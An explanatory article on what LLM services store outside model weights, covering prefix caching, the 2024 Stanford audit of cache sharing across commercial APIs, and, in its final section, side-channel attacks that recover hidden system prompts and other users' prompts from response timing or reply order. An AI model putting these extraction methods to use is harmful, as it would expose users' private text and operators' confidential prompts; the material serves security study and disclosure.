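# Prompt caches, shared KV caches and retrieval stores: what AI services remember outside the model's weights

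## What a language model service keeps between requests

A large language model is a program that continues text. When someone asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude a question, the model computes a reply from the text it receives and its weights, a large set of numbers fixed during training. Answering does not change the weights, so engineers often call language models stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one request to the next.

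People use a language model through a service, which surrounds the model with servers, schedulers and databases that many customers share. The service keeps intermediate results from prompts it has already processed, to avoid repeating the work. Many services also keep finished answers, the output of tools such as web search, or records of past conversations. Some of these stores change what later users read, while others change only how long they wait, though the length of the wait can still reveal what somebody else typed.

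Writers use "stateless" and "stateful" loosely. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the models "fundamentally stateless" because chat products create continuity by resending the old conversation or running a separate memory module. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a discussion of hosting, calls language model workloads "inherently stateful" because each request builds up a cache that the operator has to keep somewhere. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) separates three kinds of memory: what training left in the weights, what is in the current prompt, and what the product stores outside the model, such as logs, profiles and searchable documents. Lin argues that "stateless" is true only in the sense that the weights stay fixed during use, and that "it remembers everything about me" and "it remembers nothing" are both mistakes.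 The cache described in *LLMs in Cloud* has no obvious place in Lin's scheme, since it is neither weights, prompt text nor a database of documents.

### Tokens, keys and values

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The tokenizer of Llama 3, Meta's family of downloadable models, averages 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

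Almost all current chat models are transformers, stacks of layers in which each token gathers information from other tokens through an operation called attention. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, give the standard equations. At position $i$ a layer multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then computes

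$$m_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{m_{ij}}}{\sum_{t \le i} e^{m_{it}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $m_{ij}$ scores the match between the query at $i$ and the key at $j$, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The output $o_i$ is a weighted average of values, and the weights depend on how well the query at $i$ matches each key.

Both sums stop at $i$, so a token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. Everything else in the layer works on each position separately. The output at position $i$ therefore depends only on tokens 1 to $i$, and so do the keys and values at $i in every later layer. As a result, the keys and values of a prompt's first thousand tokens are the same whatever tokens follow. But the same word has different keys and values after a different opening, so if the first word changes, the stored keys and values for everything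 after it can't be reused.

Models with this one-way attention are called decoder-only. In an encoder, the other main design, each token attends to the whole text, so a new ending would change the vectors at the beginning. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, illustrate the consequence of one-way attention with a stored prompt, "The quick brown fox jumps". A server can reuse its first four words for "The quick brown fox runs", but nothing for "A quick brown fox jumps".

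A server handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it runs the whole prompt through the model at once, computes the keys and values of every token in every layer, and produces the first token of the reply. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, and each step uses the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. Because these keys and values never change, the server stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step.

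Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first token of the reply. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of more than thirty systems that manage KV caches, lists its components as queueing, prefill, memory allocation, cache lookup and, when different servers handle prefill and decoding, data transfer between machines. Prefill is the part that grows with the prompt, and it grows faster than the prompt does because the attention work rises with the square of the prompt's length.

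### Prefix caching, step by step

At first, services kept a KV cache only until its request finished. Serving engines reserved one continuous stretch of memory per request, large enough for the longest possible reply, and Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of this memory held useful data. To reduce the waste, they developed PagedAttention, which is based on how operating systems manage memory. It splits the KV cache into small blocks that can be stored anywhere in memory and records their locations in a table for each request. Their engine, vLLM, has since become one of the standard programs for running language models.

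Blocks also made sharing easy, since the tables of two requests can point to the same block. Kwon and colleagues used this for sampling several replies to one prompt, and for prefixes that a provider sets aside in advance, such as a system prompt (the instructions that an operator puts ahead of every user's message). A few months later, *SGLang* (2023) introduced an engine that kept the keys and values of prompts and replies after a request had finished, a technique called RadixAttention. The engine stores them in a radix tree, whose branches hold sequences of tokens, and compares each new request with the tree from the root to find the longest match. When a second chat begins with the same system prompt as the first, the engine splits the branch so that both chats use the common part. Later requests, including those from other users, can therefore reuse the keys and values of a finished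 request without anyone having decided in advance that the text was worth keeping.

Reusing the KV cache of an earlier request in this way is called prefix caching, or prompt caching. Engines differ in the bookkeeping. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the project's documentation, describes a version built on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data:

1. The server splits the prompt's tokens into blocks of a fixed size. Only full blocks enter the cache.
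2. For each block it computes a hash of three things: the hash of the previous block, the tokens in this block, and any extras, such as the fingerprint of an attached image or a secret "salt" that limits who can match the block. Since each hash contains the one before, the third block can match only if the first two do.
3. It looks up the hashes in order. The blocks it finds are a cache hit, and it enters them in the new request's table. A counter on each block records how many requests are using it, so that nothing in use disappears.
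4. From the first miss onwards it runs prefill as usual, and it adds each newly filled block to the cache. That includes blocks of the reply.
5. When the request ends, blocks that no other request is using join a queue of free blocks. Their contents stay where they are and later requests can still find them. The server drops a block's hash only when the block reaches the head of the queue and someone needs the space.

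The documentation works through an example of a cache with room for ten blocks of four tokens. The first request has 15 tokens. The second has 14, and its first ten are identical to the first request's, but it reuses only eight from the cache because only two of the four tokens in the third block match. After both requests finish, a third arrives with 29 tokens. Its first twelve match the first request's, and the three blocks that hold them are still in the cache. It needs five more blocks, so it takes three that were never used, one that was only partly full, and one that held later text from the first request, which stayed in the cache until then. A "free" block is one that is available for overwriting, so on a quiet server its contents can remain well after the user has gone.

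Real traffic shows the same pattern on a larger scale. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the platform behind Kimi, the chatbot of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers also published an hour's sample of requests, with all text removed and only the block numbers left. Two requests in the sample, three seconds apart, have 6,955 and 6,472 tokens, and their first twelve blocks of 512 tokens are identical. With those 6,144 tokens in the cache, the second request needs prefill for only the remaining 328.

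### How large the cache is, and where it sits

The size of a KV cache follows from the shape of the model. Li and colleagues give it in bytes as

$$2 \times L \times H_{kv} \times D \times S \times b,$$

for $L$ layers, $H_{kv}$ key-value heads (parallel copies of the attention operation), $D$ dimensions per head, $S$ tokens and $b$ bytes per number. The 2 is there because keys and values both need storing. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 dimensions, and a number usually takes two bytes. That makes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes for each token. A prompt of 5,000 tokens takes about 655 MB. The same prompt as plain text is about 20 kilobytes, so the cached form is over thirty thousand times as large.

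Llama 3 8B already cuts its cache to a quarter of the size by having each group of four of its 32 query heads share one key-value head. Kwon and colleagues calculate that OPT-13B, an older model without this sharing, needs 800 KB per token. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama, Li and colleagues put the cache at roughly 40 GiB for a 128K-token prompt and nearly 1 TiB for a hundred simultaneous requests of 32K tokens. The formula does not fit every newer design. *Context Language Models* (2026) notes that 48 of the 64 layers in the hybrid model Qwen3.6-27B use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a key and value for every token, so only the caches of the other 16 layers grow with the prompt.

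A graphics processor (GPU) has 40 to 192 GB of its own fast memory, and the weights occupy much of it. Operators who want to keep caches for longer have to move them to larger, slower storage. The survey puts GPU memory at 1 to 5 terabytes per second, the host computer's ordinary memory at tens to hundreds of gigabytes per second with a capacity of hundreds of gigabytes or more, and solid-state drives (SSDs) at only gigabytes per second with a capacity of terabytes or petabytes. The 655 MB from the example would take about 13 milliseconds to read at 50 GB/s and about 130 at 5 GB/s, so the delay on a cache hit can depend on where the data is stored.

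Some stores serve a whole cluster instead of a single machine. Mooncake pools the spare memory and SSDs of all its GPU servers, and a central scheduler picks the machine for each request partly by where the reusable blocks are. In a simulation on the published sample, Qin and colleagues found that enlarging the pool from 1,000 to 50,000 blocks raised the hit rate from 34% to 55%, but enlarging it further added almost nothing. They warn that a sample understates the capacity that full traffic would need. More than half of the blocks were never used again, while a few were read tens of thousands of times.

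Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts open models, uses Mooncake's software for the same purpose. *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* (Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov) describes a cache shared by all nodes of a cluster, so that one server can use a prefix that another computed. Data computed from one customer's prompt can therefore be stored on a machine that never handled the request. The cache also extends onto SSDs, which keeps sessions available for longer. Cloudflare asks customers to send a header that routes a session back to the region that holds its cache. When the company's heaviest internal users adopted the header, the share of input tokens that hit the cache at peak times rose from 60% to 80%.

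How long a block survives depends mostly on chance. Li and colleagues sort systems by whether they keep KV data for one request, for one session or across sessions, and add a label for systems that keep it only while space allows. They found no system whose designers had documented a contract for keeping data through a session, with a retention budget and rules for isolating sessions from each other, although deployed chat services do keep KV data between turns.

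The share of cache reuse that crosses from one conversation to another depends on the workload. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) computed the share of blocks that would hit in a cache of unlimited size. Programming and customer-service agents reached 98% and 99%, almost all of it from rereading their own long sessions. Two other workloads had similar rates, 71% and 74%, but the hits came mainly from within a session for WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and mainly from other sessions for RAGBench, a set of questions with retrieved documents attached. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025) examined traffic at a large cloud provider and found that single-turn requests mattered as much for reuse as long conversations did, contrary to what engineers had commonly assumed. Because a single-turn request has no earlier turns, its hits must come from a separate, earlier request, possibly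 from the same customer.

### A definition of "stateless"

Let $w$ be the weights, $x$ the current request, $r$ fresh randomness (models usually pick each token by a weighted draw) and $y$ the response. A service is stateless if

$$y = f(w, x, r).$$

A service with persistent state has a further input $s$, which it updates after every request:

$$y = f(w, x, r, s), \qquad s \leftarrow g(s, x, y).$$

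Whether a conversation's history counts as part of $x$ depends on who stores it. If an application on the user's own computer stores the conversation and sends all of it each time, the history is part of the request, and the service can be stateless while the user experiences a continuous chat. If the provider stores the conversation and adds it to the prompt itself, the same text belongs to $s$. The model computes on identical tokens in both cases, but who holds the record and who could delete it differ.

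The definition also has to cover timing, because a response has a delay as well as a text. A service is stateless in content if the probabilities of the possible texts, given $w$ and $x$, are the same for every $s$. It is stateless in timing if the same holds for the delay. In principle, prefix caching preserves statelessness in content but not in timing. The stored keys and values are the ones the server would have computed anyway, and vLLM's developers state that caching "won't change model outputs", although rounding in real hardware complicates this a little. A cache hit shortens the delay because it skips most of the prefill. Anyone who measures TTFT can then learn something about $s$. Security researchers call this a timing side channel.

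To audit commercial services, Gu and colleagues needed a testable definition of "stateless in timing", and theirs is stricter and more practical than a general one. Their null hypothesis is that when one user sends a prompt, the service stores no information about it that affects the time to first token (TTFT) of any future prompt from a second user. This covers any kind of store, but the result can depend on which two users are tested. A service that keeps a separate cache for each user or organisation is stateless between unrelated users but stateful for each customer. Delays from ordinary server load are treated as random variation, since they don't depend on what earlier prompts said.

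Statelessness has practical benefits besides privacy. *Attention Once Is All You Need* (2026) proposes an engine that keeps state for each session, but concedes that discarding everything makes scaling and load balancing simpler, since any server can take any request. However, a stateless service must process the whole context again for each new question about it. This uses GPU time, so providers are under strong and constant pressure to add a state $s$.

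### Four kinds of store

The prefix cache is the least visible store a request may pass through. Some services also have a semantic cache, which acts before the model does. It turns the question into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of earlier questions. If the closest one is similar enough, the service returns the old answer "instead of invoking the LLM" (*ContextCache*, 2025). *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) sets the similarity threshold at 0.90. "Weather India" and "India weather forecast" score about 0.94, so the second question gets the first one's answer if it is asked in the same session within five minutes.

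A retrieval store also works by similarity, but the model still writes the answer. The service searches a database of documents or old conversations and adds the best matches to the prompt. These databases are designed for long-term storage and, as *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) notes, can hold billions of vectors. If the model then calls a tool, a tool-result cache may return the output of an earlier identical call. *ToolCaching* (2026) points out that no single lifetime suits these results, because an encyclopedia entry may stay valid for weeks and a share price for seconds. Commercial providers set lifetimes for prefix caches, which *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found to range from five minutes to 24 hours.

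| Store | What it holds | How the service looks it up | Typical lifetime | Effect on a later response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix cache | Keys and values for blocks of tokens | Exact match of a block and everything before it | Minutes to a day, or until the space runs out | Saves time |
| Semantic cache | Finished answers, with embeddings of the questions | Similarity above a threshold | Minutes in the example above; the operator chooses | Returns content, and saves time |
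| Tool-result cache | Outputs of searches and other tool calls | Identical call | Seconds to weeks | Returns content to the model, and saves time |
| Retrieval store | Documents or past conversations, with embeddings | Nearest matches to the request | Until someone deletes the entry | Returns content to the model |

The contents of one store can also affect whether another gets a hit. Text from a retrieval store is added to the prompt, and if it sits near the front and differs between requests, every block after it has a new hash and misses the prefix cache, even when the rest of the prompt is word for word the same. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* notes that retrieved documents in general are reusable only where they recur after the same opening. A slow reply may therefore be due to either store.

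## The 2024 Stanford audit of seventeen commercial APIs

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues at Stanford University audited 17 companies that sell access to language models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send prompts and receive replies. They tested whether one customer could tell, from response times alone, what another had recently sent. Anthropic had released prompt caching as an official feature that August, and OpenAI followed in October. Other companies might have been caching without announcing it, and those that did announce it did not always explain which customers shared a cache. The researchers published their results in February 2025 and presented them that July at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences.

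### Three levels of sharing

Every provider that caches prompts needs a rule for who may reuse the stored data. The audit distinguishes three levels:

- **Per user.** Only the person who sent a prompt can later get a cache hit on it. A user is one person with one login.
- **Per organisation.** Anyone in the same organisation can get a hit. An organisation is a group of users, such as a company or a research group, with common billing and usage limits.
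- **Global.** Any customer of the provider can get a hit.

The level of cache sharing determines who can learn something from a fast reply. With per-user sharing, people can learn only about their own prompts. With per-organisation sharing, a software engineer might find out that a colleague in the legal department had sent a particular document to the model. Gu and colleagues thought this acceptable as long as customers know about it, since a company that objects can set up separate organisations for its departments. With global sharing, a stranger can run the same check.

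A hit reveals only that somebody in the sharing group recently sent a prompt with the same beginning, so the person checking must already have that text. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a later study of companies that resell access to models, notes that a hit could still confirm that a confidential prompt template is in use or that a supposedly leaked system prompt is genuine. A hit cannot identify the customer who sent the prompt. Gu and colleagues doubted that an attacker could recover an unknown prompt piece by piece.

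### How the researchers produced hits and misses

An outsider can't inspect a provider's cache, so the audit compares response times for requests that should hit the cache, if one exists, with those for requests that cannot hit it. *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, an earlier version of the paper by Gu, Li and colleagues, describes the procedure in detail.

To produce a miss, the researchers sent a prompt of 5,000 random upper- and lowercase letters separated by spaces, as in "m x N j R". Common tokenizers split text at spaces, so each letter becomes one token and the prompt is exactly 5,000 tokens long, apart from a few formatting tokens that the provider adds to every prompt. Random letters also make an accidental hit very unlikely, because with 52 letters to choose from, the chance that two such prompts share even their first ten letters is about one in 10<sup>17</sup>.

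To produce a hit, they used two roles, a "victim" and an "attacker", and controlled the accounts for both:

1. The victim sends a new random prompt of 5,000 letters, either 1, 5 or 25 times in a row.
2. The researchers copy the prompt and replace its last 250 letters with new random ones. They make sure that the first replaced letter differs from the original, so that the two prompts have exactly 4,750 tokens in common, or 95%.
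3. The attacker sends the modified prompt and measures the time to first token.

The new ending rules out the possibility that the service merely stores finished replies and returns them for identical prompts. Such a service would also answer an exact repeat quickly, but it would have no stored reply for a prompt it had never received. If the modified prompt is still faster than a random one, the service must be reusing its work on the beginning.

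To measure the attacker's time to first token, the researchers limited the reply to a single token, so the whole response took about as long as its first token. They could always try to time this on their own computer, though that measurement included the trip across the internet. In more than half of the APIs, they could also read the server's own timing, often from undocumented fields in the response headers.

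They ran the audit in four stages and dropped a model from the later stages if they detected no caching in it. In the first stage, one user sent the same prompt 25 times and then once more. The other three stages used the modified ending. In these, the victim and the attacker were first the same user, then two users in one organisation, and finally users in different organisations. If a provider had no organisations, the last stage used two separate users. The widest stage in which they detected caching gives the level of cache sharing.

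### The statistical test

If the null hypothesis is true and the service stores nothing that affects later timing, the attacker's modified prompt is just another random prompt, and both procedures draw times from the same distribution. Let $F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ be the share of times from the hit procedure that are no longer than $t$, and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ the same share for the miss procedure. The researchers collected 250 times of each kind, in random order so that a busy hour would not fall on one kind more than the other, and applied a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test statistic is the largest lead of the hits over the misses at any point:

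$$D^+ = \max_t \left[ F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t) \right].$$

If 60% of the attempted hits come back within 0.35 seconds but only 30% of the misses do, $D^+$ is at least 0.30. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, which is useful because network delays tend to be irregular, with a few very slow responses. It is one-sided because the researchers expected hits to be faster, so faster misses do not increase $D^+$.

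For two samples of equal size $n$ without ties, the probability of a lead of at least $k$ samples under the null hypothesis has an exact formula:

$$p = \binom{2n}{n-k} \Big/ \binom{2n}{n} \approx e^{-n (k/n)^2}.$$

The researchers required $p$ to be below $10^{-8}$. With $n = 250$, this takes a lead of 68 samples ($p \approx 0.8 \times 10^{-8}$), since a lead of 67 gives $p \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-8}$. The two distributions must therefore differ by at least 68/250, or about 0.27, at some point. In the last three stages, the researchers tried 1, 5 and 25 victim requests in turn and stopped at the first positive result, so they divided the threshold by three. They also divided it by two where they had both the client's and the server's timing. This raises the required lead to 70 or 71 samples.

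This threshold is much stricter than the 0.05 common in most experimental science. The researchers tested 22 models and took nine of them on to the later stages, for at most 49 combinations of model and stage, so the chance of any false alarm across them is below one in a million. However, a threshold this strict can cause the test to miss real caching.

A test is also cheap. With 25 victim requests, each of the 250 attempted hits takes 26 prompts of 5,000 tokens. That makes 32.5 million tokens, and the 250 misses add 1.25 million, for a total of about 34 million. The chat models in the audit cost $0.05 to $0.25 per million input tokens, so one test cost $1.69 to $8.44. With a single victim request, a test needs 3.75 million tokens and costs less than a dollar.

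### What they found

Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. At seven of the eight, at least one model had a cache that all customers shared.

| Provider and model | Widest sharing detected | Victim requests needed | Average precision, client's timing | Average precision, server's timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | Global | 25 | 0.80 | – |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 5 | 0.84 | – |
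| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 1 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 5 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | Global | 25 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 1 | 0.90 | – |
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | Global | 1 | – | 1.00 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | Organisation | 1 | 0.84 | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | Organisation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The other nine providers were Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI and Together. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together. The team disclosed this in the paper and said it audited Together by the same procedure as the other providers.

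The results varied between services even when the weights were the same, so a customer could not infer a service's caching from the model alone. The researchers detected caching for Claude 3 Haiku when they bought it from Anthropic but not when they bought it from Amazon. Llama 3.1 8B had a global cache at four companies and no detectable cache at three others. Sharing could also differ between one company's products, as at OpenAI, where the chat model's cache was shared within an organisation and the embedding model's cache was shared among all users.

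The results for the two chat models from Anthropic and OpenAI also provide a check on the method, because they matched the companies' documentation, which said that caches were shared within an organisation but not beyond it. They are also evidence against the possibility that the burst of victim requests itself speeds up the attacker's request that follows, for instance by waking an idle server. The researchers used the same bursts when the attacker belonged to a different organisation, and they detected no difference for these two models. The 13 models with no detectable caching had also received bursts of 25 victim requests.

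### What one measurement is worth

With 250 samples of each kind, a test can detect a difference too small to help someone judging a single response. So the researchers also measured how well a response time separates attempted hits from misses. If an attacker treats every response faster than some cutoff as a hit, precision is the share of those responses that came from the hit procedure, and recall is the share of all hit-procedure responses that are faster than the cutoff. Average precision summarises the two over all cutoffs. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here, and perfect separation would score 1.

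Most of the scores are near 0.8, but an attacker who counted only the fastest responses as cache hits could reach nearly perfect precision up to moderate recall. A very fast response was therefore good evidence that someone had sent the prompt, while a slow one was only weak evidence that nobody had.

One reason is that many attempted cache hits were actually misses. Large services run several copies of a model, and a request may go to a copy that never handled the victim's prompt. Fireworks' documentation, *Prompt caching*, confirms that its cache works only within one copy. Fireworks' results in the audit fit this explanation. Most responses took roughly 0.3 to 0.7 seconds when timed by the researchers and 0.03 to 0.10 seconds when timed by the server. The server's timing excludes network delay, which made up most of the total, but using it raised average precision only from 0.77 to 0.79.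 If network noise had been the main problem, removing it should have helped far more. It did help more with GPT-4o mini, where average precision rose from 0.79 to 0.86.

Routing may also be why the embedding models at OpenAI and Azure needed 25 victim requests. If a provider spread requests at random over 20 servers with separate caches, one victim request would give the attacker a 5% chance of reaching a server that holds the prompt. After 25, the chance would be $1 - (19/20)^{25}$, or about 72%. The figure of 20 is only an illustration, because the researchers did not know how these services route requests. But routing of this kind could make a prompt sent only once hard to find, even if the provider shares its cache globally.

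The researchers varied the conditions at Fireworks, Perplexity and Replicate, where one victim request was enough. Average precision was high and fairly stable for prompts of more than about 1,000 tokens and fell to chance as prompts became very short. It fell in the same way when they kept the prompt at 1,000 tokens and shortened the part that matched, as expected, since a short match saves little prefill. Model size made no clear difference, even though Fireworks's models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Larger models need more computation per token, but providers also run them on more hardware, which may cancel the effect.

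### DeepSeek and the limits of timing

The count of eight providers is too low, and the researchers knew that their test had missed at least one, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In August 2024, DeepSeek had announced that it would keep the caches of all API users on an array of disks (DeepSeek, 2024). Each response included the number of prompt tokens read from the cache, so Gu and colleagues could confirm that they were getting hits, but they found no significant difference between the response times of hits and misses. A two-sided test, which would also have detected slower hits, found no significant difference either. DeepSeek had promised that each user's cache was invisible to others, and the researchers' tests confirmed this.

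The audit gives no reason for the missing difference, but a figure in DeepSeek's announcement helps narrow it down. For a 128,000-token prompt, most of it cached, the delay before the first token fell from 13 seconds to 0.5. If the saving of 12.5 seconds grew in proportion to the length of the match, a match of 4,750 tokens would save about 0.46 seconds, which should be easy to detect. If it grew with the square of the length, as attention computation does, the saving would be only about 0.02 seconds. The actual saving is probably somewhere between the two, and reading from disk also takes time, which matters more for short prompts. A saving near the low end could easily be hidden by ordinary variations in server load.

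There is also a limit that no improvement in the clock can remove. Suppose that only a share $h$ of the attempted hits really hit the cache, because the others go to the wrong server. Those others take as long as any miss, so

$$F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t) = h \left[ F_{\text{true hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t) \right] \le h.$$

Even if every true hit were faster than every miss, the underlying difference could not exceed $h$. An audit with 250 samples a side and a threshold of $10^{-8}$ will therefore usually fail to detect a cache that answers fewer than about a quarter of the attempts. With 2,500 samples a side, the required difference falls to about 0.09.

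Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, ran into the same problem a year later. Between November 12 and December 8, 2025, he repeated the procedure at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks with prompts of 4,096 tokens, and also checked the number of cached tokens when a provider reported it. For GPT-4o mini, called directly from a single account, the reported counts confirmed that caching was working. But hits averaged 0.784 seconds and misses 0.825, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.13$). Gu and colleagues had detected caching in the same model by timing in 2024. At Groq, the reported counts also confirmed caching, yet hits were slower on average than misses, at 0.766 seconds against 0.460. Fahey does not explain why. A one-sided test for faster hits could miss a cache like this.

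Sun and colleagues rely mainly on token counts, which are more exact than timing. If the second account gets no cache hit, either the provider keeps the accounts apart or the cache failed on that occasion, so their test uses four requests to help tell these cases apart. Alice sends a new prompt, Bob sends the same one, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends something unrelated. If the reported numbers of cached tokens are 0, $h$, $h$, 0, with $h$ above zero, Bob has read data that Alice's request created. If they are 0, 0, $h$, 0, Alice can still reach the cached data and Bob cannot. If Alice's repeat also gets no hit, the trial is inconclusive. Gu and colleagues had a looser version of this control, since they tested for sharing between users only after detecting caching for a single user.

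However, token counts are available only if the provider publishes them. A company that caches without announcing it has no reason to report hits, and a customer who wants to check a company's claims can't rely on the company's own numbers. Timing works without the provider's cooperation. A positive result at $10^{-8}$ is strong evidence of caching, but the DeepSeek case shows that a negative result is weak evidence that a service keeps nothing.

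### Inferring a model's design from its cache

The audit also indicated that OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small is decoder-only, which the company had not published. Almost all chat models are decoder-only, but encoders are also common among the best downloadable embedding models, and a server running an encoder can't reuse its work on the beginning of a text once the ending changes.

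Gu and colleagues got cache hits on text-embedding-3-small with prompts that began the same way but ended differently. They also checked that a different ending produced a different embedding, so the service was not simply returning a stored result. If the model is a transformer, it must therefore be decoder-only.

The finding was new but not especially surprising, given what OpenAI had disclosed about its earlier embedding models. In *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training*, Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT models, which are decoder-only, and trained them further to give related texts similar embeddings. They took each embedding from the last layer's output at a special end-of-text token. This is the natural choice in a model with one-way attention, because only the last token can draw on everything before it.

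The embeddings also varied slightly. When the researchers sent the same prompt several times, most responses contained the same "normal" vector, but noticeably fast responses, presumably cache hits, often contained one that differed by around $10^{-5}$ in each coordinate. The model's vectors have length one and 1,536 coordinates by default, so a typical coordinate is about 0.026 and the change is roughly one part in 2,600. Gu and colleagues suggest that the service may store keys and values at lower precision than it computes them, so that a hit uses slightly rounded numbers. But unusually slow responses also differed from both the normal vector and the vectors on hits, which they could not explain. If the rounding hypothesis is right, the embedding a user received depended slightly on whether someone had already sent the same prompt, although the difference was far too small to matter for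 most searches.

Isolating customers from each other does not stop this kind of inference, because a single user can produce all the necessary cache hits. To prevent it, a provider would have to turn caching off or delay hits until they take as long as misses. Gu and colleagues did not think every provider needed to do so, because a model's design is at most a trade secret, not a customer's private data.

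### Disclosure and what has changed

In October 2024 the researchers reported their findings to every provider where they had detected caching, then waited at least 60 days before publishing. They mainly recommended that providers stop sharing caches across organisations. They expected this to slow responses only slightly, since unrelated customers seldom send long prompts with the same beginning. According to Gu and colleagues, at least five providers made changes, including ending global sharing and updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the cache of its embedding model before the paper came out. Neither Anthropic's chat model nor OpenAI's needed a fix, since caching for both already matched the companies' documentation.

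The results in the table therefore describe particular models at particular companies in the autumn of 2024, and don't show which services leak today. Fireworks, where a single victim request was once enough to expose a global cache, now keeps a separate cache for each account on its shared servers, and cites preventing timing attacks as a reason. When Fahey called the OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks APIs directly in late 2025, he found no sign that one account could hit another's cache. The lowest $p$-value in those tests was 0.008, far above the threshold, and none of the responses reported cached tokens from the other account.

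## Reconstructing other users' prompts, and defences that keep the cache shared

The timing test in the Stanford audit shows whether a text that the attacker already has is in the cache. To read an unknown prompt, an attacker has to use partial matches, which a prefix cache also speeds up. Suppose the cache holds "My doctor says I have diabetes". A request beginning "My doctor says I" reuses the keys and values of four words, and one beginning "My doctor says I have" reuses those of five. An attacker can therefore guess a continuation, test whether the cache holds it, and build on the guess if it does.

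Checking one token at a time makes the search far smaller. Llama 3's tokenizer has about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10<sup>51</sup> possible ten-token texts. Someone who can check each token separately needs at most 1.28 million guesses, and usually far fewer, because a language model can rank the likely continuations.

### Recovering a system prompt from response times

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, tried this on their own server, targeting a chatbot's hidden system prompt. The server ran SGLang, which can match prompts token by token, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compressed to 4 bits per weight. The attacker could use the chatbot over a local network and also send requests directly to the model behind it.

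The signal was the time to first token. The researchers estimate that this model takes about 0.45 milliseconds to prefill one extra token, but only about 0.22 microseconds to read its stored keys and values. With a single measurement, they recognised 88% of hits and mistook 10% of misses for hits. With a majority vote over ten measurements, they recognised 99% of hits and mistook 0.3% of misses for hits.

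To produce the guesses, Song and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on a public collection of more than 350,000 synthetic system prompts, holding back 200 as targets. They report an 89.0% success rate in recovering tokens, with an average of 5.57 guesses per recovered token. Each guess took 20 requests, ten with the guessed token and ten with a deliberately wrong one for comparison, so each recovered token took about 111 requests.

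Among the 100 targets where the attack did best, it recovered an average of 11.6 tokens, and the 89% is not the share of system prompts recovered. The longest recovered text had 81 tokens and took 10,260 requests. The attack stopped trying a position after 80 wrong guesses. The researchers attribute most failures to the guessing model, because the timing was accurate enough.

They also tested an easier task on a live service. They built a document summariser on DeepSeek's commercial API, where all users shared the developer's account, so DeepSeek's separation of accounts did not isolate them from each other. The attacker had 200 documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and had to tell which of them the victim had uploaded. The average accuracy was 89%, the same figure by coincidence, with 5% false alarms. This attack identifies documents the attacker already has and doesn't reconstruct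 unknown ones, but knowing that a law firm has uploaded a particular company's filings could reveal a merger.

The result contrasts with that of Gu and colleagues, who had found no timing difference at DeepSeek with prompts of 5,000 tokens. In the summariser test, cache hits took about the same time whatever the document's length, while misses became slower as it grew, so a gap too small to detect at 5,000 tokens could be obvious at 24,000. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Song and colleagues had seen faster responses to repeated prompts at DeepSeek in August 2024 with prompts of only 200 to 2,000 tokens.

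### Recovering prompts from the order of replies

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, also attacked an SGLang server of their own, running Llama 2 13B on one A100 GPU. Their attack uses the order in which replies come back, so it needs no precise clock, though later papers often describe it as another measurement of response times. When requests queue, SGLang's scheduler can serve the one with the longest cached prefix first, and this was the default. The attacker sends guesses together with filler requests. A correct guess matches one more token than a wrong one, so it is served before filler that a wrong guess would have to wait for.

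The researchers tested three sets of prompts, first with an attacker who knew nothing about them and then with one who knew the template but not the user's input.

| Prompts | Number | Fully recovered, nothing known | Guesses per token | Input fully recovered, template known | Guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in templates from a prompt marketplace | 180 | 56 | 212 | 170 | 132 |
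| Role-playing prompts | 153 | 120 | 126 | 151 | 68 |
| Short instructions | 1,000 | 899 | 172 | 997 | 50 |

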